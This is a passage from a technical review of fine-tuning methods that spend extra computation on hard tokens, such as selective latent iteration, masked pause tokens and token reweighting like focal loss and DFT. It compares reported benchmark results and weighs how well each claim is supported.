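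This rule is an oracle policy because it uses the reference token, which is not available in practice. The second iteration takes as input an average of the token vectors, weighted by the probabilities from the first iteration. It uses the same parameters as the first, plus a small adapter, which is a set of extra parameters active only in that second iteration.

The reason to select tokens is that a second iteration can turn correct predictions into wrong ones. Fu and colleagues first studied a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Ouro, an existing design that iterates on every token. The second iteration corrected 8.7% of all next-token predictions and turned another 2.1% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose from 73.1% to 79.7%. Iterating only where the first prediction was wrong raised accuracy to 81.8%, because every correct prediction stayed unchanged.

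Iterating on every token did much more harm in Fu and colleagues' own architecture. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 100,000 solutions to mathematics, science and coding problems and tested them on nine benchmarks. With two iterations on every token, the 0.6-billion-parameter model averaged 25.7%, compared with 29.9% for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 39.9%, compared with 47.5% for SFT. They call this latent overthinking, by analogy with models that abandon a correct answer after further reasoning.

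Since the oracle cannot run during generation, they train a decider to imitate it. The decider reads a token's vectors from an early, a middle and the final layer and estimates the probability that the oracle would select the token for another iteration. The model iterates if this estimate is above 0.9, which happens for about 7% of tokens. When they removed one layer to keep the parameter count equal, average accuracy was 32.9% at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.3% at 1.7 billion, gains of 3.0 and 3.8 points over SFT. At 4 billion parameters the gain was 1.7 points. When they kept the layer, the gains at the three sizes were 5.3, 6.2 and 2.2 points. On one hard problem, the 1.7-billion-parameter model generated 27 tokens per second, compared with 39 for SFT and 11 for iterating on every token.

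The decider agreed with the oracle on about 83% of decisions for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, but this does not show that it is good at finding hard tokens. Fu and colleagues' setup for the 1.7-billion-parameter model treats about 12% of tokens as hard, so a decider that never iterated would agree with the oracle about 88% of the time. The smaller model probably has more hard tokens, so a decider that never iterated would probably agree less often there.

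The oracle helped much more than the decider. On 100 mathematics problems, the 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 52 after SFT, 54 with the decider and 80 with the oracle. There is no reference text during generation, so the oracle compared the model's predictions with those of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Besides being well placed, each extra iteration therefore signaled that a much stronger model would have written something else, and the second iteration had trained only on tokens where the first choice was wrong. That hint probably explains some of the 26-point gap between oracle and decider.

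Fu and colleagues also added errors to the oracle's decisions on purpose. With 10% errors, mostly needless iterations, accuracy fell from 80% to 55.4%. They fitted a straight line to these results:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.81 - 1.41\,u - 2.73\,o,$$

where $u$ is the share of tokens that wrongly got no second iteration and $o$ the share that got one needlessly. A needless iteration thus cost about twice as much as a missed one. For this architecture at least, a signal that picks too many tokens is worse than one that picks too few.

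### Why the likelihood signal may have lost

Fu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of signals in the same paper. They trained the 0.6-billion-parameter model on mathematics only and varied the signal that defined the hard tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent on three mathematics benchmarks, with two fixed policies for comparison.

| Tokens that get a second iteration | MATH500 | AMC23 | OlympiadBench | Average |
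|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong top prediction | 51.2 | 32.5 | 23.9 | 35.9 |
| High cross-entropy | 47.4 | 21.2 | 20.4 | 29.7 |
| High entropy | 42.0 | 21.9 | 16.9 | 26.9 |
| None | 47.2 | 23.4 | 18.8 | 29.8 |
| All | 32.8 | 15.6 | 10.2 | 19.5 |

The cross-entropy signal did no better than skipping the second iteration, and the entropy signal did worse. The paper refers readers to an appendix for the exact definitions, but the conference version's appendix does not give them. Elsewhere the paper uses "cross-entropy" for a token's negative log-likelihood under the SFT model that supplies the labels. If the comparison used the same definition, its cross-entropy signal is the one DIT uses. The paper also does not state the cutoff above which a token counted as hard.

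The likelihood signal may have done worse because it makes the second iteration's task less consistent. When the first iteration got every selected token wrong, the second can learn to move away from the first choice. A likelihood cutoff can also select tokens like "spring", where the first choice was right and moving away from it makes the prediction worse. High-entropy tokens should include even more cases where the first choice was right. It is less likely that the decider had trouble learning the labels. Entropy labels should be easier to learn than labels that depend on an unseen reference token, because entropy is a function of the model's own output, yet entropy did worst.

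The cutoff may matter more than the signal. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues allowed up to three iterations, which required ranking the hard tokens. A yes-or-no signal cannot rank tokens, so they ranked all tokens by cross-entropy and gave extra iterations to the top 12%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 52.8% with two iterations and the wrong-prediction signal, and 47.8% with SFT. The average was only 48.6% when the top 66% of tokens got extra iterations. Likelihood therefore worked well in this larger model when it selected few tokens, and it may have selected too many in the 0.6-billion-parameter comparison.

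The difference could also be noise. AMC23, which has only 40 problems, accounts for 3.8 of the 6.2 points by which the wrong-prediction signal beats cross-entropy. On MATH500 the difference is 3.8 points, with a standard error of about 3.2 if the two scores came from independent samples. The wrong-prediction signal scores higher on all three benchmarks, but the table reports only one trained model per signal. These results are reasonable evidence that the choice of tokens matters, and weaker evidence that likelihood is a poor way to choose them.

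DIT has each model score its training text for itself, and two further experiments support this practice. When the 0.6-billion-parameter model's mistakes defined the hard tokens for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the larger model's gain over SFT shrank from 5.0 points to 0.9. Randomly flipping 10% of the hard-token labels reduced the gain less, to 3.1 points. Hard tokens therefore appear to be specific to each model.

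DIT also appears to rescore the text with the current parameters throughout training. When Fu and colleagues tried this, recalculating the hard tokens from the model as it learned, average accuracy for the 0.6-billion-parameter model collapsed to 5.5%. Errors may reinforce themselves, because once the first iteration gets a token wrong, that token moves to the second iteration and the first no longer receives direct training on it. DIT would be less exposed to this problem because it always selects five tokens per answer.

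### Gains without the second iteration

Fu and colleagues also tested models that had trained with two iterations but could use only one when answering. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with one layer removed averaged 49.6% on the nine benchmarks, 2.1 points above SFT, compared with a gain of 3.8 points when it could use a second iteration. The model with all its layers gained 3.1 points with one iteration and 6.2 when it could use a second. About half of the gain therefore came from training's effect on the first iteration.

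This makes it more plausible that DIT can help a model that answers without pauses. Both methods put extra computation between the model's ordinary state at the preceding word and the selected tokens, so the easier tokens have more influence on how that state develops. It is unclear whether this causes the gain, because Fu and colleagues did not test a model that simply skipped the hard tokens in training.

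Latent Thoughts Tuning gave a different result. Ignoring the latent steps during the test lowered the score by 9.1 points at 3 billion parameters and 6.5 at 8 billion, which left the smaller model 7.2 points below SFT and the larger one 0.6 above. These models had learned to generate latent steps and rely on them, so removing the steps took away part of their context, whereas a Think-at-Hard model already handled most tokens with a single iteration.

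### Choosing tokens during generation

The simplest way to avoid the missing reference token is to use entropy from the start. Bhattacharjee, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion*, do this without any training. They first run a model normally on a benchmark and set a threshold that about 5% of its tokens exceed in entropy. When the model then generates answers, each token above the threshold goes through the top $L$ layers again, up to three times. The input to those layers is

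$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{in}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{h}^{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\mathbf{h}^{\text{after}},$$

a mixture of the vector that originally entered the top layers and the one that came out, rescaled to the same length. With $\alpha = 0$ the layers would receive their original input and produce their original output, so the method would reduce to ordinary generation.

Qwen2.5-3B scored 64.6% on MATH-500 with ordinary generation. With $L = 4$, it scored 65.4% at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 65.0% at 0.2, solving four and two more problems out of 500. Accuracy fell to 56.6% at 0.5 and 10.4% at 0.7, as the recomputed state had more influence on the result. These layers had never learned to process their own output, much as an ordinary model has not learned to use pauses.

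Bhattacharjee and colleagues get their gains from voting. Different values of $L$ lead to different answers, so they generate one answer for each value from 1 to 10 and take the most common. Across eight models and six mathematics benchmarks, this beat a single ordinary answer in 38 of 48 cases and tied in 7. The largest gain on MATH-500 was for Llama 3.1 8B, from 44.8% to 58.0%. But voting helps with almost any source of varied answers. They compared their method with ordinary random sampling only once, again for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500. Voting over ten sampled answers scored 72.6%, and voting over ten values of $L$ scored 69.2%. Combining sampling with different values of $L$, again with ten answers, scored 74.2%, about eight problems more than sampling alone.

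These results show that recomputing uncertain tokens changes answers often enough to be useful, but not that it improves any single answer. They also do not show that entropy picked the right tokens, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not vary the threshold or try random positions. Fu and colleagues provide some support for using entropy. They found that its distribution differed clearly between tokens where the model's top prediction was right and tokens where it was wrong. Entropy can therefore help guess where a model is wrong during generation, even though it made a poor training label.

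*HALO* (Zhang, 2026) instead trains a small add-on for a frozen model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. A gate uses the model's current scores for the next token, and their change since the previous refinement step if there was one, to skip tokens whose prediction is already stable or whose estimated need for refinement is low. A separate score, meant to predict how much a token would gain from further refinement, then selects up to about 35% of the eligible tokens for a stage that uses more computation. Of the signals these methods use, this score is meant to measure the quantity closest to $G_t$. Neither the gate nor the score needs the reference token after training.

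Zhang trained the add-on using 4,000 chat examples and compared it with add-ons that refine every token once or twice. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects and GPQA-Diamond covers graduate-level science, both with multiple-choice questions. Scores are percentages, and those for the add-ons are averages over six training runs.

| Method | Refinement steps per token | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
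| Frozen model | 0 | 38.54 | 31.82 | 35.18 |
| One step everywhere | 1 | 38.49 | 32.32 | 35.41 |
| Two steps everywhere | 2 | 38.43 | 32.07 | 35.25 |
| HALO | 0.776 | 38.33 | 33.00 | 35.66 |

HALO scored 0.48 points higher on average than the frozen model. It did slightly worse on MMLU-Pro, and its 1.18-point gain on GPQA-Diamond equals two or three of that test's 198 questions. Zhang calls the overall gain modest.

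The efficiency result is better supported. On held-out text, HALO predicted 70.66% of tokens correctly, compared with 69.60% for the frozen model and 70.67% for the version that takes two refinement steps at every token. HALO used well under half as many refinement steps as the two-step version, but this count excludes the computation needed to run the gate, and Zhang did not measure running time. The gain of about one percentage point over the frozen model barely changed the benchmark scores.

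## What an inserted pause does, and whether its position matters

The two main explanations of how a pause could help a model suggest different positions for it. One is that the pause adds useful computation, in which case it has to be present when the model answers and come after the information that computation uses. The other is that a masked pause changes what the model learns, in which case the model can benefit without pauses in its answers, as DIT models would have to. The best position then depends on which predictions ordinary training would have changed.

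### Pauses as extra computation

London and Kanade (2025) proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that pauses let some transformers compute functions they could not compute otherwise. They compared transformers with Boolean circuits, networks of logic gates that turn $n$ input bits into a yes or no. The class $\mathsf{AC}^0$ contains the functions that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with $n$. The larger class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ also allows threshold gates, which check whether more than a given number of their inputs are 1.

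The transformers in the proof have a fixed number of layers and store each number with a fixed number of bits. The length of their vectors grows with $\log n$. For these transformers,

$$\mathsf{TF}(\text{no pauses}) \subsetneq \mathsf{TF}(\text{polynomially many pauses}) = \mathsf{AC}^0.$$

To show that pauses are enough to reach $\mathsf{AC}^0$, London and Kanade give every gate and every wire of a circuit its own pause. Two transformer layers simulate each circuit layer. The first copies the gates' values to the wires, and the second combines them at the gates where the wires end. Without pauses, the transformer has only $n$ positions, and a circuit of some fixed polynomial size can simulate it. Some functions in $\mathsf{AC}^0$ need larger circuits, so the transformer cannot compute every function in $\mathsf{AC}^0$. This argument assumes that a designer may choose the parameters separately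 for each input length.

If the number of bits per stored number grows with $\log n$, the transformers with pauses can compute exactly the functions in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. London and Kanade could not prove that transformers without pauses are unable to compute all of these functions, because too little is known about what $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuits cannot do.

The theorem gives little reason to expect much from five pauses, since the construction may need many times more pauses than input tokens. Pauses also cannot fully replace extra layers, because for any number of layers, a deeper transformer can compute some functions that a shallower one cannot, even with polynomially many pauses. The theorem also shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them.

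London and Kanade's own experiment shows how hard training can be. They trained a two-layer transformer to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Without pauses, its accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. With one pause per bit, it was more accurate than a version without pauses in which every position could see the whole string, though that version was nearly perfect up to 200 bits. But the pauses had their own training targets. The $j$-th pause was trained to output whether the string had at least $j$ 1s. When the final answer was the only target, no version beat chance at any length. The masked pauses in DIT have no targets of their own.

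*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested whether a transformer does better with a row of dots before its answer. In the main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. On lists of 12 strings, a transformer with 34 million parameters scored 66%, close to chance, when it had to answer at once, and 100% with the dots. Each dot can check one pair of strings, so the number of dots grew with the square of the list's length.

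The model learned to use the dots only when half its training examples replaced them with a written solution made up of independent pair sums. When trained on dots alone, it scored about 71% on lists of 14, no better than with no dots. When later steps in the written solutions used earlier results, the model failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs. Most worked solutions have steps that depend on earlier results. For example, the second line of the duck-egg answer uses the 9 from the first.

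Large models have since learned to use filler without such training, and Brauer and colleagues traced what happens at the filler positions. When a question asked for the sum of two recalled facts, they could read the first fact from the vectors at early filler positions, the second from later ones and the sum just before the answer. When they replaced the filler's stored vectors with those from a similar question, the model became much more likely to give that question's answer. Filler helped between the question and the answer but not before the question, because the model cannot process a question it has not yet read.

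DIT's pauses also come after the question, but they are absent when the model answers, so extra computation cannot explain DIT's gains on Phi-2.

### Pauses as a change in training

Kim and colleagues propose that a masked pause helps by changing which vector learns to predict the next token. Suppose $s$ is the text up to the period that ends one reasoning step, and $y$ is the first token of the next step. In SFT, the model predicts $y$ from the vector at the period. The gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters, is

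$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{SFT}} = J_\theta(s)^\top \big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid s) - \mathbf{e}_y\big).$$

Here $J_\theta(s)$ describes how the model's scores for the next token after $s$ depend on the parameters, and the bracket is the difference between the predicted distribution and the actual token. With a pause after the period, the model predicts $y$ from the pause:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{pause}} = J_\theta(s, \text{pause})^\top \big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid s, \text{pause}) - \mathbf{e}_y\big).$$

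The mask removes the period's prediction target. Training still affects the period's vector indirectly, because the pause and later tokens attend to it. Without the mask, the model would be trained to predict the pause from the period, and the period would again receive a direct gradient.

From this, Kim and colleagues hypothesize that masked pauses overwrite less of what the model learned earlier, and that the token before a pause is freer to hold information useful later.

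They tested the first hypothesis on number sequences that follow the rule

$$x_{t+1} = (a_t x_t + c_t) \bmod 37,$$

with a fixed list of coefficients $a_t$ and $c_t$. A small transformer learned one list and then trained on a second, either normally or with a masked pause after every number. Both versions learned the second list almost perfectly. On the first list, the loss rose to about 6 nats without pauses but only 1.5 with them, a fourfold difference that held across eight repetitions.

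Guessing evenly among the 37 possible numbers would give a loss of $\ln 37 = 3.6$ nats. The model trained without pauses therefore did worse than guessing on the first list, presumably because it now applied the second list. The model trained with pauses kept much of what it had learned. But the size of the effect is uncertain. In a longer version of the experiment, the losses after the same switch were 5.76 without pauses and 2.74 with them, about a twofold difference. After two more lists, the losses were 8.83 and 6.04, so both models did worse than guessing.

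The toy task also favors pauses. Nothing in a starting number shows which list applies, so ordinary training on the second list has to replace the answer learned from the first. In the version with pauses, the second list always came with them and the first never did, so the model could use them to tell the lists apart. Kim and colleagues tested that model on the second list only with pauses present. The experiment therefore does not show that the model keeps the new skill without pauses, which fine-tuning with masked pauses requires.

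They also prove a guarantee that applies when fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly. If no token's score moves by more than $\delta$, an earlier top prediction survives whenever its lead over the runner-up was more than $2\delta$. Let $\Phi(r)$ be the share of earlier predictions with a lead above $r$, and let $\delta$ be the bound on score changes under SFT. The guaranteed shares of surviving predictions are then

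$$\text{SFT: } \Phi(2\delta), \qquad \text{masked pauses: } \Phi(2\beta\delta).$$

Masked pauses have the stronger guarantee if $\beta < 1$. That condition should hold if training through the pause moves the parameters in directions that have little effect on the earlier predictions. Kim and colleagues expect $\beta$ to be small at step boundaries, but their reasons are informal.

For the second hypothesis, they fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on 3,000 synthetic mathematics problems in which every step ends in a whole number. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a number from the model's vector for the period at the end of each step. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were correct.

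| Model | Current step's result | Next step's result |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 18.2 | 7.5 |
| SFT | 13.3 | 6.2 |
| Unmasked pauses at step boundaries | 27.0 | 9.4 |
| Masked pauses at step boundaries | 28.2 | 10.4 |

The period seems to hold more information when it no longer has to predict the next step's first word. But unmasked pauses had nearly the same effect here, and in the larger experiments below they did no better than SFT. So the extra information alone probably does not explain the gains from masked pauses.

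Realistic training also provides some evidence. Qwen3-1.7B's average entropy at step boundaries on GSM8K was 0.500 before fine-tuning, 0.278 after SFT, and 0.365 after fine-tuning on mathematics with masked pauses at those boundaries. Average entropy across all tokens hardly differed between the two fine-tuned models, so the pauses mainly affected predictions at the boundaries.

It is less clear that accuracy rose because the model forgot less. Of the mathematics problems the original model could solve, the model trained with pauses solved 90.0% and the SFT model 89.2%. Of the problems the original model had failed, they solved 41.1% and 38.2%. These figures imply that about three quarters of the gain came from newly solved problems.

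### Equal numbers of pauses in different places

Kim and colleagues' method, Masked Boundary Pause, puts one masked pause at each step boundary, usually a line break. They compared it with other placements that used the same number of pauses, about 16 per mathematics example and 27 per code example. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved.

| Placement | GSM8K | MATH500 | MATH | AMC23 | Minerva | Math average | Code average |
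|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pauses (SFT) | 82.41 | 63.40 | 62.98 | 27.50 | 20.59 | 51.38 | 65.17 |
| Appended to the prompt | 79.68 | 59.20 | 60.96 | 30.00 | 22.79 | 50.53 | 66.60 |
| Random | 81.35 | 60.80 | 63.26 | 20.00 | 23.16 | 49.71 | 65.34 |
| Least likely tokens (DIT) | 68.01 | 57.20 | 56.38 | 30.00 | 20.22 | 46.36 | 66.90 |
| Step boundaries | 83.02 | 61.00 | 64.56 | 37.50 | 23.16 | 53.85 | 67.70 |
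| Step boundaries, unmasked | 80.97 | 62.20 | 62.64 | 27.50 | 23.16 | 51.29 | 64.88 |

In mathematics, inserting pauses at step boundaries beat SFT by an average of 2.5 points, but 2.0 of those points come from four more correct answers on AMC23, a small benchmark. Without AMC23, the average gain is 0.6 points. The evidence that DIT does worse than SFT is much stronger. On MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, DIT scored 6.6 points lower, a difference of nearly seven standard errors.

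An appendix repeats the mathematics comparison on five more models. The averages below cover the same five benchmarks.

| Model | SFT | Appended | Random | DIT | Step boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.38 | 50.53 | 49.71 | 46.36 | 53.85 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.32 | 59.34 | 60.89 | 56.65 | 63.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.46 | 67.09 | 64.23 | 66.01 | 66.14 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.06 | 25.86 | 27.44 | 23.68 | 33.39 |
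| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.94 | 42.21 | 43.73 | 36.20 | 46.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.70 | 45.59 | 47.15 | 42.27 | 51.05 |

Placing pauses at step boundaries beat SFT on all six models, and still did so by 0.6 to 3.5 points when AMC23 was left out. DIT, which places pauses at the least likely tokens, scored below both SFT and random placement on every model except Qwen3-8B. On that model, DIT nearly matched step boundaries, and appended pauses did best. Random placement is a fairer baseline here than in the DIT paper, because the random pauses in the printed example appear to fall between whole tokens.

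That conclusion applies to a competing group's rerun of DIT, which differed from the original. To match the number of pauses, the rerun used about 16 per mathematics example, while Kim, Kim and Thorne used five and never tried more than ten separate positions. The later paper describes its version of DIT only as placing pauses before low-likelihood target tokens, so it is unclear whether the positions changed as the model learned.

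The printed example resembles the duck-egg answer. The problem is to round 543.55, 25.23 and 299.98 to the nearest tenth and add the results. DIT's seven pauses come before "First", "let's", the number that opens a list, a closing bracket, "less", "final" and the answer, 868.8, when it is repeated at the end. None comes before a rounded number or the first appearance of the sum.

A mismatch between training and testing, which grows with the number of pauses, may help explain DIT's low scores. Sixteen pauses remove about three times as many of the hardest predictions from training as five do. Random pauses mostly remove easy predictions. Pauses at step boundaries also remove hard ones, but these are predictions of how the next step begins, which could be worded in many ways. This would explain the usual ranking, but Kim and colleagues did not test the explanation.

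Position mattered much less for code. DIT's 1.7-point gain over SFT on Qwen3-1.7B comes from solving eight more of HumanEval's 164 problems and one more of MBPP's 378. The other two code scores use the same problems with stricter tests. On three larger models, DIT scored between 0.5 points below SFT and 0.6 points above it. Pausing at step boundaries did slightly worse than random placement on Qwen3-4B and slightly worse than DIT on Llama 3.1 8B. The placements may also overlap more in code, since all five of DIT's pauses in the earlier Python example came at line ends.

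Kim and colleagues also used five benchmarks of knowledge and common sense to measure how well the models kept their general abilities. The table gives Qwen3-1.7B's average scores, calculated from the results in the appendix.

| Placement | After mathematics training | After code training |
|---|---|---|
| No pauses (SFT) | 47.1 | 44.1 |
| Appended to the prompt | 47.9 | 46.2 |
| Random | 49.9 | 49.7 |
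| Least likely tokens (DIT) | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| Step boundaries | 50.2 | 48.9 |

Masked pauses inside the answer seem to have protected these abilities about equally well wherever they were placed. This supports the idea that pauses reduce overwriting, but reduced overwriting then cannot explain why pauses at step boundaries did better in mathematics. The protection may also be specific to this model. After mathematics training, pauses at step boundaries averaged up to one point below SFT on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and the two smaller Llama models.

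The method also works in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on the answers it generates. Kim and colleagues let the model generate answers without pauses and inserted pauses only when computing the update, so any benefit had to come from training. The average over four mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.4 for Qwen3-4B. Without the gain from three AMC23 problems, the larger model's average would have fallen.

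### Sentence markers that the model writes itself

In *Think in Sentences*, Liu, Li and Xu (2026) also found that sentence boundaries are good positions, but they used unmasked markers. The model learns to write these markers at the end of each sentence, so they are present when it answers.

One set of experiments involved no training and only added markers to the worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose in 14 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Qwen2-7B improved from 73.9% to 81.7% on GSM8K and from 38.1% to 50.6% on DROP, a reading comprehension test, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 gained 0.3 and 4.0 points on the same tests. Because the parameters never changed, these gains cannot come from reduced overwriting.

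Extra computation does not fully explain the gains from inserted markers. With Qwen2-7B, markers at sentence ends worked better than markers after fixed numbers of tokens. Distinctive symbols improved every task tested, whereas ordinary words such as "and" often did worse, even though both lengthen the text. The markers may help partly by showing the model how the text is organized.

Liu, Li and Xu also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on general instructions and compared sentence markers with ten pauses appended to the prompt. The scores are percentages.

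| Benchmark | SFT | Appended pauses | Sentence markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.48 | 75.44 | 74.91 |
| MATH | 30.86 | 33.50 | 31.58 |
| DROP | 48.50 | 55.97 | 54.26 |
| MMLU | 59.02 | 56.11 | 60.13 |
| MMLU-Pro | 34.25 | 35.71 | 40.71 |
| GPQA | 26.93 | 24.16 | 27.43 |
| HumanEval | 56.71 | – | 62.80 |

Sentence markers beat SFT on all seven benchmarks, but appended pauses did better than markers on GSM8K, MATH and DROP. The best position seems to depend on the task, with markers doing better on tests that rely more on knowledge.

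These results conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, who found that unmasked boundary pauses gave lower average mathematics scores than SFT on Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and the two smaller Llama models. The studies used different models, training data and ways of finding boundaries, so the reason for the conflict is unclear. *Pause-Tuning for Long-Context Comprehension* (Begin, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) put pauses after each paragraph of long inputs. Attention rose sharply at several pauses, but the study did not compare pause positions.

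### DIT's preliminary experiment

The DIT paper includes an earlier comparison of pause positions, using Phi-2 on GSM8K. Kim, Kim and Thorne had noticed that low log-likelihoods cluster between sentences and where equations start and end, so they first placed pauses there by rule. GSM8K answers repeat each calculation in a machine-readable form between the equals sign and the result, and two of the rules put pauses on either side of this annotation.

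| Placement | Number of pauses | Masked? | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pauses (SFT) | 0 | – | 52.08 |
| Before the annotation | 10 at each position | No | 53.90 |
| After the annotation | 10 at each position | No | 52.53 |
| Sentence ends | 10 at each position | No | 53.82 |
| Least likely tokens | 5 in total | No | 47.15 |
| Least likely tokens (final DIT) | 5 in total | Yes | 56.33 |

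The final version of DIT scored 2.5 points higher than placing pauses at sentence ends, but the two methods differ in masking and the number of pauses as well as position. When both used unmasked pauses, placing them at low-likelihood tokens scored 6.7 points lower than placing them at sentence ends, a difference of more than three standard errors.

The unmasked comparison is also biased, because the model had to learn where to write the pauses. The end of a sentence is easier to detect than a point where the next word of a reference answer will be one to which the model assigns a low probability. A fair comparison would need results for masked pauses at sentence ends, which Kim, Kim and Thorne do not report. On Qwen3-1.7B, masking raised the mathematics average for step boundaries by 2.6 points. A similar gain for Phi-2 would have put sentence ends at 56.4%, level with DIT.

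Low-likelihood positions and sentence boundaries also overlap. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) reports that a language model's loss on stories peaked right after sentence boundaries. DIT therefore tends to put some of its pauses at boundaries, as it did twice in the rounding example, and the rules differ mainly in the pauses within steps. An experiment could separate the effects of likelihood and position by putting equal numbers of masked pauses before probable and improbable tokens, both at boundaries and within steps, but none of these studies made that comparison.

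## Training harder on improbable tokens, or less hard

Kim, Kim and Thorne attribute DIT's gains to a larger loss on hard tokens. They say a pause before an improbable token makes that token even harder to predict, so its loss rises and the model learns more from it. They compare this with focal loss, a training rule that concentrates on hard examples. Much recent work on fine-tuning instead makes the model learn less from improbable tokens.

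### Whether a larger loss explains the gains

Their evidence is that training loss is higher with pauses and that the lowest log probabilities later rise, though that rise need not reflect more accurate predictions. The higher loss fits poorly with their other claim, that pauses help the model predict the tokens that follow. Both can be true only if the benefit appears later, once the pauses are gone. In that case, the pauses would make training harder rather than provide useful computation.

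Making training harder can help, as with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and often makes models generalize better. Kim, Kim and Thorne describe pauses as a kind of regularization too. But they also write that DIT makes the model fit the dataset more closely, whereas a higher training loss suggests a looser fit, at least while the pauses are present.

The loss curves do not show that the extra loss comes from the hard tokens either, because they average over all real tokens. The pause is new to the model and stays in the context for the rest of the answer, so it could also worsen predictions of easy tokens. A better test would compare the loss on the selected tokens alone, with and without the pause.

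### How hard ordinary training already pushes

For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, a language model computes a score $z_v$, known as a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Write $p$ for the probability of the reference token $y$. Its loss is

$$\ell = -\log p = -z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u},$$

and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y} = p - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = P(v) \quad \text{for } v \neq y.$$

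Gradient descent pushes the reference token's logit up with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token, and pushes every other logit down in proportion to its own token's probability. The upward push is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.9 for a token with probability 0.1. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary fine-tuning therefore already corrects the model most strongly on the tokens it gave the lowest probability.

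The push cannot exceed 1, although the loss has no upper limit. If a pause lowers a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss doubles from 2.30 to 4.61, but the push rises only from 0.90 to 0.99. Raising the loss on tokens that are already improbable therefore does little to make the model learn more from them. The pause may still change how the push affects the parameters, but the loss does not measure that.

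At the five hardest positions, the mask also makes training act on the prediction from the pause instead of the one the model needs when it answers without pauses. In this respect DIT resembles methods that drop improbable tokens from the loss. The two predictions share parameters, so some of what the model learns at the pause may carry over to the other prediction.

### Focal loss

*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced focal loss for finding objects in images, where easy examples are so numerous that they swamp the ordinary loss. It multiplies the loss by a factor that shrinks as the prediction improves:

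$$\text{FL}(p) = -(1-p)^\gamma \log p.$$

With $\gamma = 2$, the loss is $0.81 \times 2.303 = 1.865$ at $p = 0.1$ and $0.01 \times 0.105 = 0.00105$ at $p = 0.9$. The first is about 1,770 times the second, compared with 22 times for cross-entropy.

Focal loss gets this ratio by shrinking the loss on easy examples. It also lowers the loss on hard ones, from 2.30 to 1.87 at $p = 0.1$. DIT leaves the weight of easy tokens unchanged and, according to Kim, Kim and Thorne, raises the loss on five hard ones. To match the focal ratio, a pause would have to multiply the loss at $p = 0.1$ by 81. The two methods may both shift emphasis toward hard tokens, but by very different amounts.

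### Giving improbable tokens less weight

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, introduced Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gave that token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t) \log p_t.$$

The notation $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the factor as a constant. The push on the reference token's logit becomes $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and almost zero for very improbable tokens. The table compares it with the push under other rules, including one that ignores tokens with a probability below 0.2.

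| Rule | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (SFT) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 1.06 | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| DFT | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Cross-entropy, only if $p \geq 0.2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Wu and colleagues derive their rule by writing the SFT gradient as if the model were sampling its own tokens, as in reinforcement learning:

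$$\nabla_\theta \log P(y) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim P}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[v = y]}{P(v)}\, \nabla_\theta \log P(v)\right].$$

The model earns a reward only when it samples the reference token, and the factor $1/P(v)$ magnifies that reward when the token is improbable. The DFT paper attributes unstable training and poor generalization to this factor, and multiplies by $P(v)$ to cancel it. But the model rarely samples an improbable token, and this already cancels the factor, so the push in SFT never exceeds 1. The derivation is therefore a weak reason to expect DFT to work, and the case for it rests on the experiments.

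Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 mathematics solutions from NuminaMath-CoT and tested them on five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% before fine-tuning, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. DFT had a higher average than SFT for all five models, though Llama 3.2 3B averaged only 3.2% after SFT and 4.7% after DFT.

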